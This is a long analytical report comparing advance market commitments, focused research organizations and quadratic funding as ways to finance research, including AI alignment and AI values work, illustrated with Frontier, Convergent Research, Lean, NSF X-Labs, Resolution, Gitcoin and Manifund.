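Frontier is closer to a test of whether an advance market commitment can prompt invention. Stripe, Google and other companies set it up in 2022 to buy about $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. At the time, only a dozen or so firms were trying to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. By June 2026 there were hundreds, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). The new funding brought the total commitment to $1.8 billion.

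Deliveries have been much slower. Frontier's *Progress*, updated in October 2026, lists $679 million of contracts for 1,835,427 tons, or about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%. Some of the rest is not due for years. One contract announced in October pays $11.7 million for 20,932 tons to be removed between 2028 and 2031. Deliveries are also growing quickly, and 63,800 of the delivered tons have come since November 2025. But Frontier (2026) told its buyers in January that many suppliers had faced delays or fallen short of their contracts in 2025 because of failing hardware, slow verification and waits for storage.

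Buyers can afford these failures because most of the money is due only on delivery. Frontier typically signs these larger contracts, called offtakes, for $10 million to $50 million. It pays younger companies up front, usually $250,000 to $1.5 million each, through research grants and small advance purchases. It has examined more than 500 companies, and it chooses its suppliers and agrees a price with each. So Frontier combines push and pull funding, and has to pick promising companies much as a grantmaker does. We can't tell from the industry's growth how much the pull funding contributed, especially because more than 350 other companies have started buying carbon removal since 2022.

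Frontier's experience also suggests that a funder can start before the specification is complete. In 2022 there were no independent standards for verifying permanent carbon removal, and measuring it in oceans and farm soils was particularly unreliable. Frontier's *Accelerating research and innovation for high-potential carbon removal approaches* describes suppliers delivering verified tons from both by 2025. However, everyone already agreed that the unit was a ton of carbon dioxide and that removing more was better, so they only had to learn how to measure it.

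Frontier worries most about who will buy carbon removal later. It thinks the industry will need hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2050, mostly from government spending or from purchases that governments require. It therefore favours places where such policies exist or seem likely when it commits new money. If the policies never come, suppliers may have built plants that nobody will pay to run.

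### Devices for data centres and "AI safety credits"

Delaney favours pull funding for hardware that lets one party check how another uses its AI chips, and suggests a commitment to buy a set number of devices that would make a data centre "inference-only". Such a centre could run existing AI models but not train new ones. If two countries agreed to pause AI development, they could fit these devices without shutting down the services people already use.

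This could make a reasonable AMC. The specification might state which chips the device must work with, how much it may slow them down, and how long it must withstand experts trying to defeat it. Delaney would also consider a prize for a working prototype, but a commitment to buy thousands would encourage a manufacturer to build a production line. Having one might matter if governments signed an agreement and wanted to enforce it within months.

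The later market is less certain than it was for vaccines, because few data centre owners would choose to restrict their own machines. Like Frontier's suppliers, the manufacturer would depend on governments to create demand. Rival countries would also have to trust the committee that tested the device. Delaney's suggestion is one sentence long and gives no quantity, price or funder. Nobody appears to have launched such a commitment.

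"AI safety credits" are even less developed. A commenter on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that a group was thinking about an AMC for such credits and invited others to help. The commenter didn't explain what a credit would represent, and the idea seems to have gone no further.

A related proposal shows one way to define a unit. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes a regulator that would limit the computing power available for high-stakes training and require developers to hold tradable permits to use it. A developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computing power. This would give companies a reason to pay for safety, but independent evaluators would still have to decide how much each safeguard was worth. If they misjudged it,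 developers would buy the wrong safeguards in large quantities.

### Drafting a contract for the values question

An advance market commitment is a much worse fit for the values question. A committee could require an answer to cover ten standard dilemmas consistently, but the principles that an AI should always obey the majority and that it should always protect the minority might both pass. To choose between them, the committee would have to do the moral reasoning that the funder meant to buy.

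There is also nothing to buy in quantity. Gavi needed millions of doses because each child needs their own, but everyone can use the same argument. The funder could pay per paper, but it would probably get many papers and no better answer. If it pays for one answer, it is offering a prize. The proof also needs to be bought only once, though a prize suits it well.

A funder could instead pay $1 million each time an AI developer adopted the answer. This would provide a unit to pay for, and adoption might suggest that somebody wanted the result, as a country's contribution does for a vaccine. But a developer has reason to prefer a moral rule that is cheap to follow and offends few customers, whatever its effect on everyone else, so paying by adoption would encourage researchers to supply such rules.

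There would also be no later market to take over from the funder. An AMC is supposed to bring the price close to the cost of producing one more unit, which is practically zero for a published argument. The philosophers would therefore earn nothing after the subsidy ran out, whereas Gavi's suppliers could still earn the tail price.

### Surveys and audits by the unit

A funder could still use an advance market commitment (AMC) to buy some of the evidence that research on values needs, such as a dataset of thousands of interviews, which firms can count and auditors can check. Survey firms already exist in most countries, so an ordinary contract would be enough there. An AMC makes more sense where a firm would first have to recruit and train interviewers.

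Suppose setting up to run interviews in one country costs $60,000, each interview then costs $15, and the funder wants 1,000 interviews a year for five years. It could offer $45 each for the first 2,000 and cap the price at $15 for the other 3,000. The extra $30 on each early interview would just cover the set-up cost, so the funder would need to offer slightly more to leave the firm a profit. The firm could then sell further interviews to universities, or to AI companies that want to know how people in that country view their products. If there are no other customers, the funder might as well sign a five-year contract and pay the set-up cost directly.

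An advance market commitment could also buy audits. An auditor could ask an AI system 1,000 questions about contested moral issues in twenty languages and measure how often its replies broke the developer's published rules. Graders would not know which system had produced each reply, and a committee could repeat some of the tests. The audit could reveal, for example, that a system protects a patient's privacy in English but not in Hindi, though it would not establish whether the rules were right.

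Such audits could eventually have paying customers. Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteer, and protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Under such a law, developers would have good reason to pay for certification, and an auditor that had grown with a funder's help could compete for the work. Without that protection, developers might stop buying audits as soon as the subsidy ended, especially if the results embarrassed them.

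The specification would be harder to keep stable than a vaccine's. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms may lobby for product requirements that favour their own approach, and AI companies could press for tests that their models already pass. Developers could also train their systems on known questions, so auditors would need new ones every year. A ten-year contract would therefore have to let the committee change the test. But the committee could then make the test too expensive to run, and auditors would invest less if they feared that. Two-year contracts would reduce the problem, though auditors would then invest only in what they could pay off in two years.

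## When does a focused research organization fit?

Auditors on two-year contracts have little reason to build anything that takes five years to pay off. A funder who wants such a product can fund a focused research organization (FRO) in advance for several years to build it and give it away. An FRO is a temporary nonprofit that works much like a start-up. Like a project grant, this is push funding, but it pays for one large product and the whole team needed to build it.

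### Too big for a laboratory, too unprofitable for a start-up

MIT traces the idea of focused research organizations to conversations among researchers, most of whom were trying to map the brain in Ed Boyden's laboratory there. They realized that other fields had similar problems. In *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, published in *Nature* in 2022, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues argued that academia, venture capitalists and government laboratories all fail to tackle certain medium-sized projects.

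The Federation of American Scientists, in *Emerging Technology*, blames the incentives at universities and companies. Universities do not reward medium-sized or large interdisciplinary teams, or projects that are unlikely to produce publishable results. A chemist who spends four years improving a dye for somebody else's microscope may have little to show a hiring committee. Companies will pay for four years of engineering, but they need to sell the result, which rules out a tool that everyone can use for free.

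DNA sequencing shows what such a tool can do. Marblestone and Gamick note in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) that the cost of sequencing a million base pairs fell from over $5,000 to less than a penny in two decades. Researchers then used cheap sequencing in ways its inventors hadn't anticipated, such as identifying species from air and water samples. But the drop in cost took a lucky mixture of a huge government project, academic discoveries and industrial engineering, and Marblestone and Gamick want a way to produce smaller advances of this kind on purpose.

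### Staff, money, milestones and an ending

In 2021 Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up FROs and helps run them. They looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time employees could complete in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. The *Nature* article, in the passage reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation, allowed for up to $100 million. An FRO with 20 staff and $35 million for five years can spend $350,000 per person per year, including equipment.

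The founders are often scientists, and graduate school rarely taught them to manage a large project. Some struggle to make big decisions quickly, or to release a product before it feels perfect. Convergent now recommends that they have executive coaches and that they hire early for operations and engineering leads with industry experience. Its staff also sit on FRO boards, deal with funders, and help change the strategy or replace executives when a project is in trouble.

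Convergent's approach to milestones has changed most. The *Nature* article proposed fixing them in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in a measuring system's resolution or a set amount of data. Many early proposals copied DARPA, the American defence research agency, which writes numerical goals into its contracts. But Marblestone and Gamick found that teams could not forecast the right milestones years ahead. An FRO now keeps a fixed overall aim, changes its intermediate goals as it learns, and revises its short-term plans several times a year. It also has go/no-go points, at which the team tests the project's premise and may abandon the project.

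A team that wants to make brain mapping a hundred times cheaper could therefore replace one chemical stain with another without breaking a promise to its funder. If after two years the team had found no stain that distinguished neighbouring cells, it should stop. This arrangement tolerates failure more than a grant with fixed deliverables does, so it is closer to what Manso recommends for exploration, but only while the overall aim still looks achievable.

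Convergent asks each team to plan from the start for what happens when the money runs out. A permanent foundation, a government or a company might take over the team's tool, or a larger research project might absorb it. The team also has to find users before it disbands, because a working prototype that nobody adopts does little for a field. Each FRO recruits a committee of experts to help with this.

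Raising more money halfway through a project is difficult, so Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible before launch. This gives the staff some security, but funders must commit tens of millions of dollars before the team has tested its riskiest assumption. Convergent is looking for ways to start projects with just enough money to work on the first set of problems, and to build the full organization only if the team can solve them.

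### Convergent's record so far

Convergent Research reports securing almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions since 2021, and launching almost a dozen FROs. Split evenly among eleven FROs, that would be about $36 million each, near the middle of the intended range, though some of the money presumably pays for Convergent itself.

Convergent Research's 2026 job advertisement, *AI Partner*, gives a higher count of "over 14" organizations. The two figures probably measure different things. The lower one covers FROs that are Convergent's subsidiaries, while the advertisement refers to "scientific organizations" in general, which may include the similar projects that Marblestone and Gamick say Convergent has helped other people establish. A few launches since the lower count could also explain part of the difference.

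Some FROs have produced measurable results. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute, which works on measuring proteins, has described methods that let a laboratory analyse nearly thirty times as many samples in parallel. Others were still working towards their goals in 2025, including E11 Bio, which wants to cut the cost of mapping brain wiring by a factor of 100. The first FROs were only then reaching the end of their planned lives.

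There appears to be no independent evaluation of the FRO model. Most of what is known about its results comes from Convergent, and many of the other accounts are by advocates. For example, *A New Model for Science*, from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, argues for including FROs in the government's science policy. It is encouraging that more than 30 funders have paid for FROs, but they mostly did so before there were results to judge.

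An evaluator could start by checking what happened to the ideas that Convergent turned down. Its call for proposals with ARIA, the British research agency, drew nearly 100 applications, and five teams went on to a six-month residency. If universities or companies built many of the best rejected tools within a few years anyway, the gap would be smaller than Marblestone and his colleagues think. With so few teams the answer would be rough, but it would be the first evidence on whether focused research organizations produce work that would not have happened without them.

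In 2026 Convergent began recruiting a partner to build a portfolio in what it calls AI resilience, meaning society's ability to benefit from AI while withstanding its risks. The advertised areas include biological defences, software that engineers can prove secure, independent monitoring of AI systems and ways to keep track of the truth when AI-generated content is everywhere. The portfolio is still mostly an intention, and the partner is expected to help at least one founding team towards a plan that funders could support within the first six months. One of the ARIA teams was already working on hardware for governing AI, much like the devices that Delaney wants funders to buy.

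Nothing on the list is directly about what AI systems should value. The closest item, in Marblestone and Gamick's 2025 article, is technology for democratic deliberation among large numbers of people. Like OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, funding it would pay for a way to collect and combine people's views.

### Lean, from bottleneck to tool

The Lean FRO develops software that would help with the first test case, the proof. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check, so readers don't have to trust the author.

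Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, ten years before the Lean FRO opened. Convergent suspected that better infrastructure for mathematics would be valuable because so much other science depends on math, even though mathematicians seem to need little more than pen and paper. Its staff identified Lean as a way for mathematicians to build on one another's proofs with confidence.

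That requires a lot of ordinary engineering. Somebody has to make the checker fast enough for very long proofs, fix bugs and write manuals for mathematicians who have never programmed. This work produces few papers, and a free language earns no licence fees, so it falls into the gap that Marblestone and his colleagues described.

Marblestone and Gamick report that many mathematicians have adopted Lean and that it has become key to using AI to prove theorems. An AI system may produce a thousand attempts at a proof, most with errors that would take an expert hours to spot. Lean can reject the invalid ones without anybody reading them. The same method can prove that software has certain properties, such as never revealing a password, which might make computer systems more secure.

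It is harder to say how much of this the FRO achieved. Lean already had users when Convergent noticed it, and progress in AI would have increased the demand for automatic checking anyway. The full-time team presumably improved Lean's dependability more and faster than volunteers and academics would have, but nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

Lean also shows why a focused research organization should plan for the end of its funding. People who have written thousands of proofs in a proof checker need someone to keep it working, so the job is never really finished. AI companies that use Lean have the money and a reason to help pay for this maintenance, so Lean should be easier to hand over than most free tools. A survey of moral judgements might have no users like that when its funding ends.

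### Public money for whole teams

Convergent's early research suggests that science has perhaps 100 to 200 problems suitable for FROs. At $20 million to $50 million each, solving them all would cost $2 billion to $10 billion. Philanthropists are unlikely to provide that much, so advocates of the model want governments to pay.

Britain has begun to support FROs on a small scale. Convergent expects its work with ARIA to produce at least one new FRO. Another government programme, the Research Ventures Catalyst, has given initial support to Bind Research, which studies proteins that are hard to target with drugs.

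The American plans are much larger. In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs" to apply AI to science. Each would receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. That December the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of basic research outside medicine, asked for comments on a similar initiative called Tech Labs. One of its advisers told The Scientist that existing models of team research had inspired Tech Labs (*NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative, Researchers Respond*).

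NSF renamed the initiative X-Labs when it launched in May 2026 and promised $1.5 billion over ten years, less than the $1.75 billion that the cheapest version of Watney's plan would cost. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes three phases. Selected teams first receive up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning, due to start in December 2026. The teams NSF keeps then get $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, and those that pass another review can receive the same again.

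A team that completes every phase could therefore receive from about $40 million to $300 million. At $300 million each, the whole budget would pay for five teams. When proposals for one of the first topics were due in July, NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing which teams would advance from planning to full funding. Its officials presented the open terms as flexibility, but applicants who have to plan without knowing how they will be judged might disagree.

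X-Labs would be little help with research that no customer buys. NSF wants teams to go beyond publications and datasets and produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". An FRO exists because private investors won't pay for its work, so a team whose final product was a free dataset would have trouble meeting NSF's aim. Research on values also has no obvious place in the five topics for 2026, which are scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, biological sequences and the physical limits of computing.

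NSF is also launching X-Labs while its ordinary grants are under pressure. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'* (2026) reports that the White House had proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, although Congress had largely rejected similar cuts a year earlier. NSF made about 8,800 new research grants in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 11,000. Inna Vishik, a physicist who welcomed the initiative, told The Scientist that she hoped it would not "cannibalize" broad support for basic science. A philosopher or a small survey group could lose more from a drop in ordinary grants than they could gain from X-Labs.

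### Resolution and its portfolio of bets

The largest new organization for independent AI alignment research resembles an FRO in some ways. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, the group that Manifund's regrantors had supported, launched it in June 2026 as Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution. They think AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear. Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in training will also behave well in situations nobody can safely test.

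Resolution's $160 million grant comes from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. The Institute's alignment team had previously run the Alignment Project, whose first 60 grants totaled about $36 million. The same people now have more than four times as much for one organization.

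| | A typical FRO | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Nonprofit with a full-time team | Nonprofit with a full-time team |
| Staff | 10 to 30 | 40 to 80 planned within two years |
| Money | $20–50 million | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
| Lifespan | 3 to 7 years | No end announced |
| Aim | One tool, dataset or method | Several lines of research |
| Leadership | Founders committed to one plan | Directors with substantial autonomy |
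| Tests of progress | Changing goals and go/no-go points | Some money depends on hiring and computing needs |

Resolution also intends to publish openly by default, after checking that a result would not be dangerous to release. It expects engineers to work alongside theorists, as an FRO would, and to automate much of the research. When Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* advertised for a senior manager, Resolution was a couple of months old and had almost 30 staff.

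But Resolution is pursuing what it describes as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", rather than building one defined product. One bet is on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers that would otherwise be too hard to check. The theory may show that the systems would be honest if they both played perfectly, but that doesn't help if ordinary training never leads them to play that way. Specialists in how neural networks learn might be able to tell whether it does. Resolution's founders want these specialists and the theorists in the same building, because separate organizations that exchanged ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years.

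The conditional $52 million also differs from a milestone payment because it depends on hiring and computing needs rather than research results. Resolution could meet the condition by showing that it can use the money, without making any progress on alignment. That may be sensible when nobody can say which theorem should be proved by next autumn, but it leaves Coefficient Giving relying heavily on its opinion of the researchers, much as a grant reviewer relies on an opinion of the applicant.

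Outside opinion doesn't add much yet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed the launch in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, but he was commenting on the plan. Resolution itself acknowledges a likely drawback. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so recruiting them may make it harder for other organizations to start. It also doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, which may reduce opportunities for the next generation.

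The areas it lists do not include research on values. Its founders say learning theory could reveal the knobs that control a model's behaviour without revealing the right settings, and they hope methods such as debate will help find those. But someone judging a debate about whether to tell a patient's family the diagnosis still needs a view on whose wishes should count.

### A bigger version of the dataset

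The dataset is a definite product, needs several kinds of expertise and would be free to use, so it seems to suit an FRO. The $1 million survey in the earlier examples is too small for one, though, because a funder could hire a survey firm to do it.

An FRO makes sense for something more ambitious. Suppose the team interviews 2,000 people a year in each country for five years. At $20 an interview, that costs $10 million. Twenty staff at $200,000 a year cost another $20 million, for a total of $30 million. Besides organizing the interviews, the staff would write and test the questions, compare translations, build software for searching the answers and help AI developers use them. A survey firm under contract would collect answers to the questions it was given, while an FRO could discover in the second year that its questions about family mean different things in Lagos and Seoul, and change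 them.

The team could also set a go/no-go test in the first year by interviewing the same people twice, a month apart, with slightly different wording. If a large share switched sides, the dataset would be measuring the wording more than their moral judgement. The funder could then close the project after spending perhaps $3 million of the $30 million.

After the five years of work, a university archive could look after the data and a network of survey institutes could continue the interviews. A company might do both more reliably, but it would want to charge for access, and smaller research groups would lose access first. The funder should decide who will take over before it pays for the work.

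### A team with no finishing line

The values question fits much less well, although Convergent's move away from rigid milestones removes one obstacle. A team of philosophers wouldn't have to predict in its first month what it would be arguing in its fourth year. It could make a good answer to the question its fixed aim and plan its work each quarter, such as writing up thirty difficult medical cases or answering the best objection to majority rule.

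But the team could complete every one of these plans and still not know whether it was closer to its aim. The people mapping the brain can compare this year's cost with last year's, but if the philosophers abandon majority rule in favour of protecting minorities, competent judges will disagree about whether that is progress. A go/no-go decision is difficult for the same reason, because an objection that persuades half the board to stop may persuade the other half that the work needs another year.

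A tight-knit team may also be a poor way to do this kind of research. The engineers at an FRO have to agree on a design because their parts must work together. If philosophers agreed early on a framework and the director assigned them pieces of it, they might write faster but would have less reason to ask whether the framework was mistaken. The question would still be open when the organization was due to close after seven years, and a director who needed to show funders a success could be tempted to declare it answered.

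### Shared tools for moral research

Someone who likes the FRO model could reply that the team should build the tools that everyone working on the question needs, such as the dataset, instead of trying to answer it. Another tool would be a test bench where a philosopher could write a rule, such as "follow the majority unless it would seriously harm a minority", and see how an AI system applied it to 5,000 cases. The philosopher might find that the rule gave absurd results whenever a person belonged to a majority in one respect and a minority in another.

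This is a good argument, because such tools have users, running costs and faults that engineers can fix. Sharing a team would also save money. If forty research groups each needed half the time of an engineer paid $150,000 a year, they would spend $3 million a year in total, while a shared team of ten would cost $1.5 million. The groups could also compare their results, which is hard when each invents its own cases.

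A shared tool risks settling more questions than its builders intend. A mathematician who chooses Lean over another proof checker still deals with the same theorems, but researchers who choose different moral tools may not be studying the same questions. A test bench of short dilemmas with two possible answers would favour principles that give quick verdicts. It would be of little use to a philosopher who thinks the AI should ask more questions or help people reach a compromise. A survey of individuals leaves out what a community would decide after discussion. Once a $30 million tool exists, researchers will have good practical reasons to work on the questions it can handle.

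Resolution's founders have a similar worry about technical research. They think safety work at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and they admit the same could happen to them. Their answer is to give research directors control over different areas. This could also work for moral tools, with one director building surveys and another building methods for group deliberation. But it would work only if whoever controls the budget doesn't gradually shift it towards the approach with the most impressive numbers.

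A funder could also delay the commitment. NSF's nine-month planning phase costs up to $1.5 million per team, so funding three teams with rival designs would cost at most $4.5 million. Philosophers who disagree with one another could then try all three designs and report which of their own ideas they could not test with each. If no single design worked for all of them, the funder would do better to keep funding two smaller teams than to put the whole $30 million into one.

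## What does quadratic funding do, and who should decide which values research is worth paying for?

A funder who cannot choose between rival teams could let the people who would benefit choose. Under quadratic funding, anyone can give money to the projects they value, and the funder adds a match that depends more on how many people gave than on how much they gave. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed the rule for sponsors who want to pay for public goods but don't know which ones people need. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain whose users have since run many of the trials of quadratic funding.

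### The square of the sum of the square roots

To find a project's funding, take the square root of each donation, add up the roots and square the total. With donations c₁, c₂, … cₙ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and its square is 100, so the project receives only the $100. If a hundred people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100, so the project receives $10,000. If ten specialists give $100 each, the roots also add up to 100 and their project receives the same $10,000, although they gave ten times as much in total as the hundred small donors.

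The funder pays the difference between this sum and the donations, which comes to $18,900 for the three projects. Few funders can promise to pay whatever the formula demands, so in practice they fix the size of the matching pool and shrink every match in the same proportion. A pool of $1,890 would pay a tenth of each full match:

| Supporters | Donated | Full match | Match from a $1,890 pool | Project receives |
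|---|---|---|---|---|
| One donor of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| A hundred donors of $1 | $100 | $9,900 | $990 | $1,090 |
| Ten specialists giving $100 each | $1,000 | $9,000 | $900 | $1,900 |

A fixed pool also makes the projects compete. If 200 people now give $1 each to a fourth project, it receives about $1,280 from the pool, and the hundred donors' match falls from $990 to about $320, even though their own donations haven't changed.

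### Why the rule gives the efficient amount

A public good has the right amount of funding when one more dollar would bring its users a combined benefit of exactly one dollar. Ordinary donations fall well short of that amount. Suppose a hundred people would each gain 5 cents from another dollar of research. The dollar would produce $5 of total benefit, but none of them would spend a dollar to gain 5 cents.

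Under the quadratic rule, a small increase in one person's donation raises the project's funding by a multiple of that increase. The multiple is the sum of the square roots of all the donations, divided by the square root of that person's own donation. For a hundred equal donors the multiple is 100, so an extra cent from one of them raises the project's funding by a dollar. If that dollar of funding is worth 5 cents to each donor, each will pay a cent to get it. Donors stop giving more when another dollar of funding is worth only a cent to each of them, and therefore a dollar to the whole group.

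The argument also works when donors give different amounts. Donor i, who gives cᵢ, stops when another dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) dollars to them. These fractions add up to one, so the last dollar of funding is again worth one dollar to the donors combined.

The proof assumes that people know what the project is worth to them, care only about their own benefit, decide separately and have one identity each. It also assumes that they treat the matching money as free. This is plausible when a philanthropist pays, but if the pool is limited, the project will still get too little. Buterin and colleagues calculate that with matches at a tenth of the full rate, people stop giving when another dollar for the project would be worth about $10 to all of them combined. If thousands of people benefit, that is still much better than ordinary donations, and widely supported projects all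 fall short by about the same factor.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding gives a project too much money if its donors also care about one another. In their example, one project benefits two people and a second benefits one person who has many friends. The friends donate for that person's sake, and if there are enough of them, the second project gets nearly the whole pool, even though it helps half as many people.

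### One person with a hundred accounts

A donor can exploit the rule by posing as many people. Splitting $100 among a hundred accounts gets the project $10,000 if the pool pays the full match, or $1,090 if it pays a tenth of the match. If the donor also controls the project, the extra money is profit. Buterin and colleagues say that quadratic funding cannot get started unless someone controls this kind of fraud.

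*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates what the same trick would cost at five organizations whose members vote with digital tokens, if each account's votes equaled the square root of its tokens. At one of them, Uniswap, an attacker with enough accounts could match the honest voters for about $75,000, roughly a four-thousandth of what it would cost if every token counted equally. These estimates are for votes, not matching pools, but the square root rewards splitting across accounts in both.

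Checking identities does not stop real people from cooperating. If two researchers each give $100 to their own project, neither project gets a match. If they each give $50 to both projects, each project receives $200. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes a similar exchange in quadratic voting, where two colluding voters can each multiply their voting power by √2.

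A bigger conspiracy can take more but may be hard to hold together. Suppose a hundred people each put $1,000 into a sham project, with matches at a tenth of the full rate, and share the proceeds equally. Each receives $10,900, a profit of $9,900. But a member who secretly keeps the $1,000 still receives $10,692, all of it profit, so cheating the others pays better than cooperating. Buterin and colleagues use a similar example to argue that such groups tend to fall apart unless they can monitor and punish their members. This is less reassuring when the members are friends, or honestly believe in the project and don't want to cheat.

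### What the defences cost

The usual defence against fake accounts is an identity check. Giveth, a donation platform, ran rounds in late 2025 in which donations counted towards the match only if the donor passed Passport, according to its *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*. Passport is a service that scores the evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person. Honest people who cannot or will not provide that evidence can still donate, but their donations don't affect the match.

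That loss may bring little benefit. The organizers of a round for the Avalanche blockchain required two identity checks, then dropped them from the final calculation. *Announcing Round #1 Results* explains that a manual review had found no sign of fake accounts and the requirement had only a minor effect on the results.

In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin proposed another defence, this one against collusion. In the full match, each pair of donors adds twice the square root of the product of their gifts. A hundred people who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and at $2 a pair they produce the match of $9,900. Without a limit, two colluders who pay enough into a sham project can extract any sum they like. Under Buterin's design, a pair counts for less as the two donors support more of the same projects, which limits what any two people can take. But a hundred fake accounts still form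 4,950 pairs, so the funder also needs identity checks.

The limit can also penalize people who agree without conspiring. In the discussion of *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, one reader imagined a large group of strangers who all care about climate change and support every project on it. Their donations would count for less the more consistently they gave.

Miller and colleagues designed a version of quadratic funding called cluster matching, which reduces a project's match when its donors are similar to one another. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, had used cluster matching in 89% of its rounds since the method was introduced, distributing just over $4 million. The researchers also interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, six of whom said that the original rule favoured the most popular projects. The managers strongly preferred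 cluster matching, and it produced better outcomes in simulations. But eight people is a small sample, and the researchers were evaluating their own design.

### Donors and dollars on Gitcoin

Gitcoin has attracted many small donors. Its *GG22 Results & Recap* reports that over 28,000 people gave $294,972 in autumn 2024, an average of about $10 each, and a matching pool of $1.5 million added about $5 for every dollar they gave. The following April, 9,991 people gave $95,278 in the open-source rounds, according to *GG23 Results & Recap* (2025). The number of donors may not have fallen as sharply as it seems, because the GG22 count covers more kinds of round.

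By late 2025 Gitcoin was using several other funding methods alongside quadratic funding. Luz reports in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* that the two quadratic rounds Giveth ran for Gitcoin distributed $300,000 among 64 projects, with 1,286 donors. Some suspicious accounts got past the identity checks, but Giveth found that removing them had no practical effect once it had applied cluster matching. This is encouraging, although Giveth could only test the accounts it had caught.

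These figures don't show that the donors chose better projects than a panel would have. One manager told Miller and colleagues that donors look through the list for projects they know or have a connection to. Another said that donors don't have time to read every description, so a lot depends on how many people can remember a project's name.

The science rounds were much smaller. The *Gitcoin Grants 23 DeSci Community Round Report* (2025) describes a round that shared $5,000 among 21 projects in areas such as healthcare data and scientific publishing. The rules list a matching limit of 5%. If that applied to each project, none could have received more than $250, and an equal split would have given each about $238, so donors would have had almost no influence on how the money was divided.

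### Giving experts more weight

A quadratic funding round in spring 2026 tried to combine public donations with expert judgment. It funded work to protect Ethereum's users from theft and software faults, and Giveth (2026) announced that verified security experts would have extra weight. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports that 3,934 donors gave more than $315,000 to 134 projects. The matching pool was worth about $1.3 million at the exchange rate in Giveth's announcement. Of the 200 recognized experts, 172 donated, and the matching formula gave them four times the normal weight.

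The organizers found clusters of fake accounts and money moving in circles, and excluded both from the matching. They also capped each project at 5% of the pool. The project that received the most, an emergency response service called SEAL 911, came close to the cap, and several other SEAL projects finished in the top ten. EtherWorld, a media partner of Giveth, calls the round a success but warns that one group of organizations could come to dominate.

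Someone also had to choose the experts. EtherWorld's *An Introduction to Ethereum’s DAO-Funded Security Model* says that an AI agent scored the candidates against ten weighted criteria drafted by one of the organizers. The criteria included a record of responding to attacks. Such a list would be harder to draft for moral expertise. Giving credit for academic publications would produce a different group from giving credit for years spent settling disputes in a village, and the two groups would probably support different research.

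### Manifund's community round

Manifund ran a quadratic funding round in 2024 that included AI safety. An anonymous donor provided $200,000 for projects that serve the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Manifund (2024) offered each participant $100 to $800 to give away, with larger sums for people who had done more in the movement. These sums used up half the donation within hours, and the other half was the matching pool. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 340 participants.

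Manifund paid out the match to 54 projects, but four of them received 64% of the money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received the most, $24,628. Half the projects received less than $500 each.

Thirteen projects were plainly about AI, and they received about $21,000 in total. Act I, which explores how groups of AI systems and people behave together, received $14,830 of that. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, received $1,501. Participants may have assumed that MATS had other funders, so they didn't necessarily think Act I was ten times as valuable. No project was mainly about what values an AI system should serve. Two conferences on AI, animals and digital minds came closest, and together they received about $2,000.

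The organizer was not very worried about cheating, because participants could not withdraw the money for themselves and the sums were small. He relied mostly on what people said about their own roles in the movement. Nobody seems to have reported collusion, but an agreement between two people to support each other's projects would not show up in the list of payments. One participant thought that trading support would corrupt the result, and another thought it was basically fine if each person cared somewhat about the other's project.

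The round also departed from a basic assumption of the theory. In the proof, the size of a donation shows how much somebody values a project because they could have kept the money. Most participants in Manifund's round could not keep the money they gave away, so their choices showed only which projects they preferred to others. But the budgets let people with little money of their own take part. Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already distributed resources fairly. Handing out budgets is one way to get closer to that, although Manifund's bonuses gave established members more.

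Another weakness came from the fixed pool. In the discussion of Manifund's announcement, one reader advised people to divide their money in proportion to how effective they thought each project was. Another replied with a counterexample. Suppose you like projects A and B equally and think C is useless, and other people have already given $1 to B and $1 to C. If you give your dollar to B, 80% of the pool goes to projects you like. If you split it between A and B, only 77% does. You therefore do better by giving it all to B, even though A has no other supporter. The first reader answered that this effect is small when each project takes a small share of the pool, but Lightcone later took a quarter of it.

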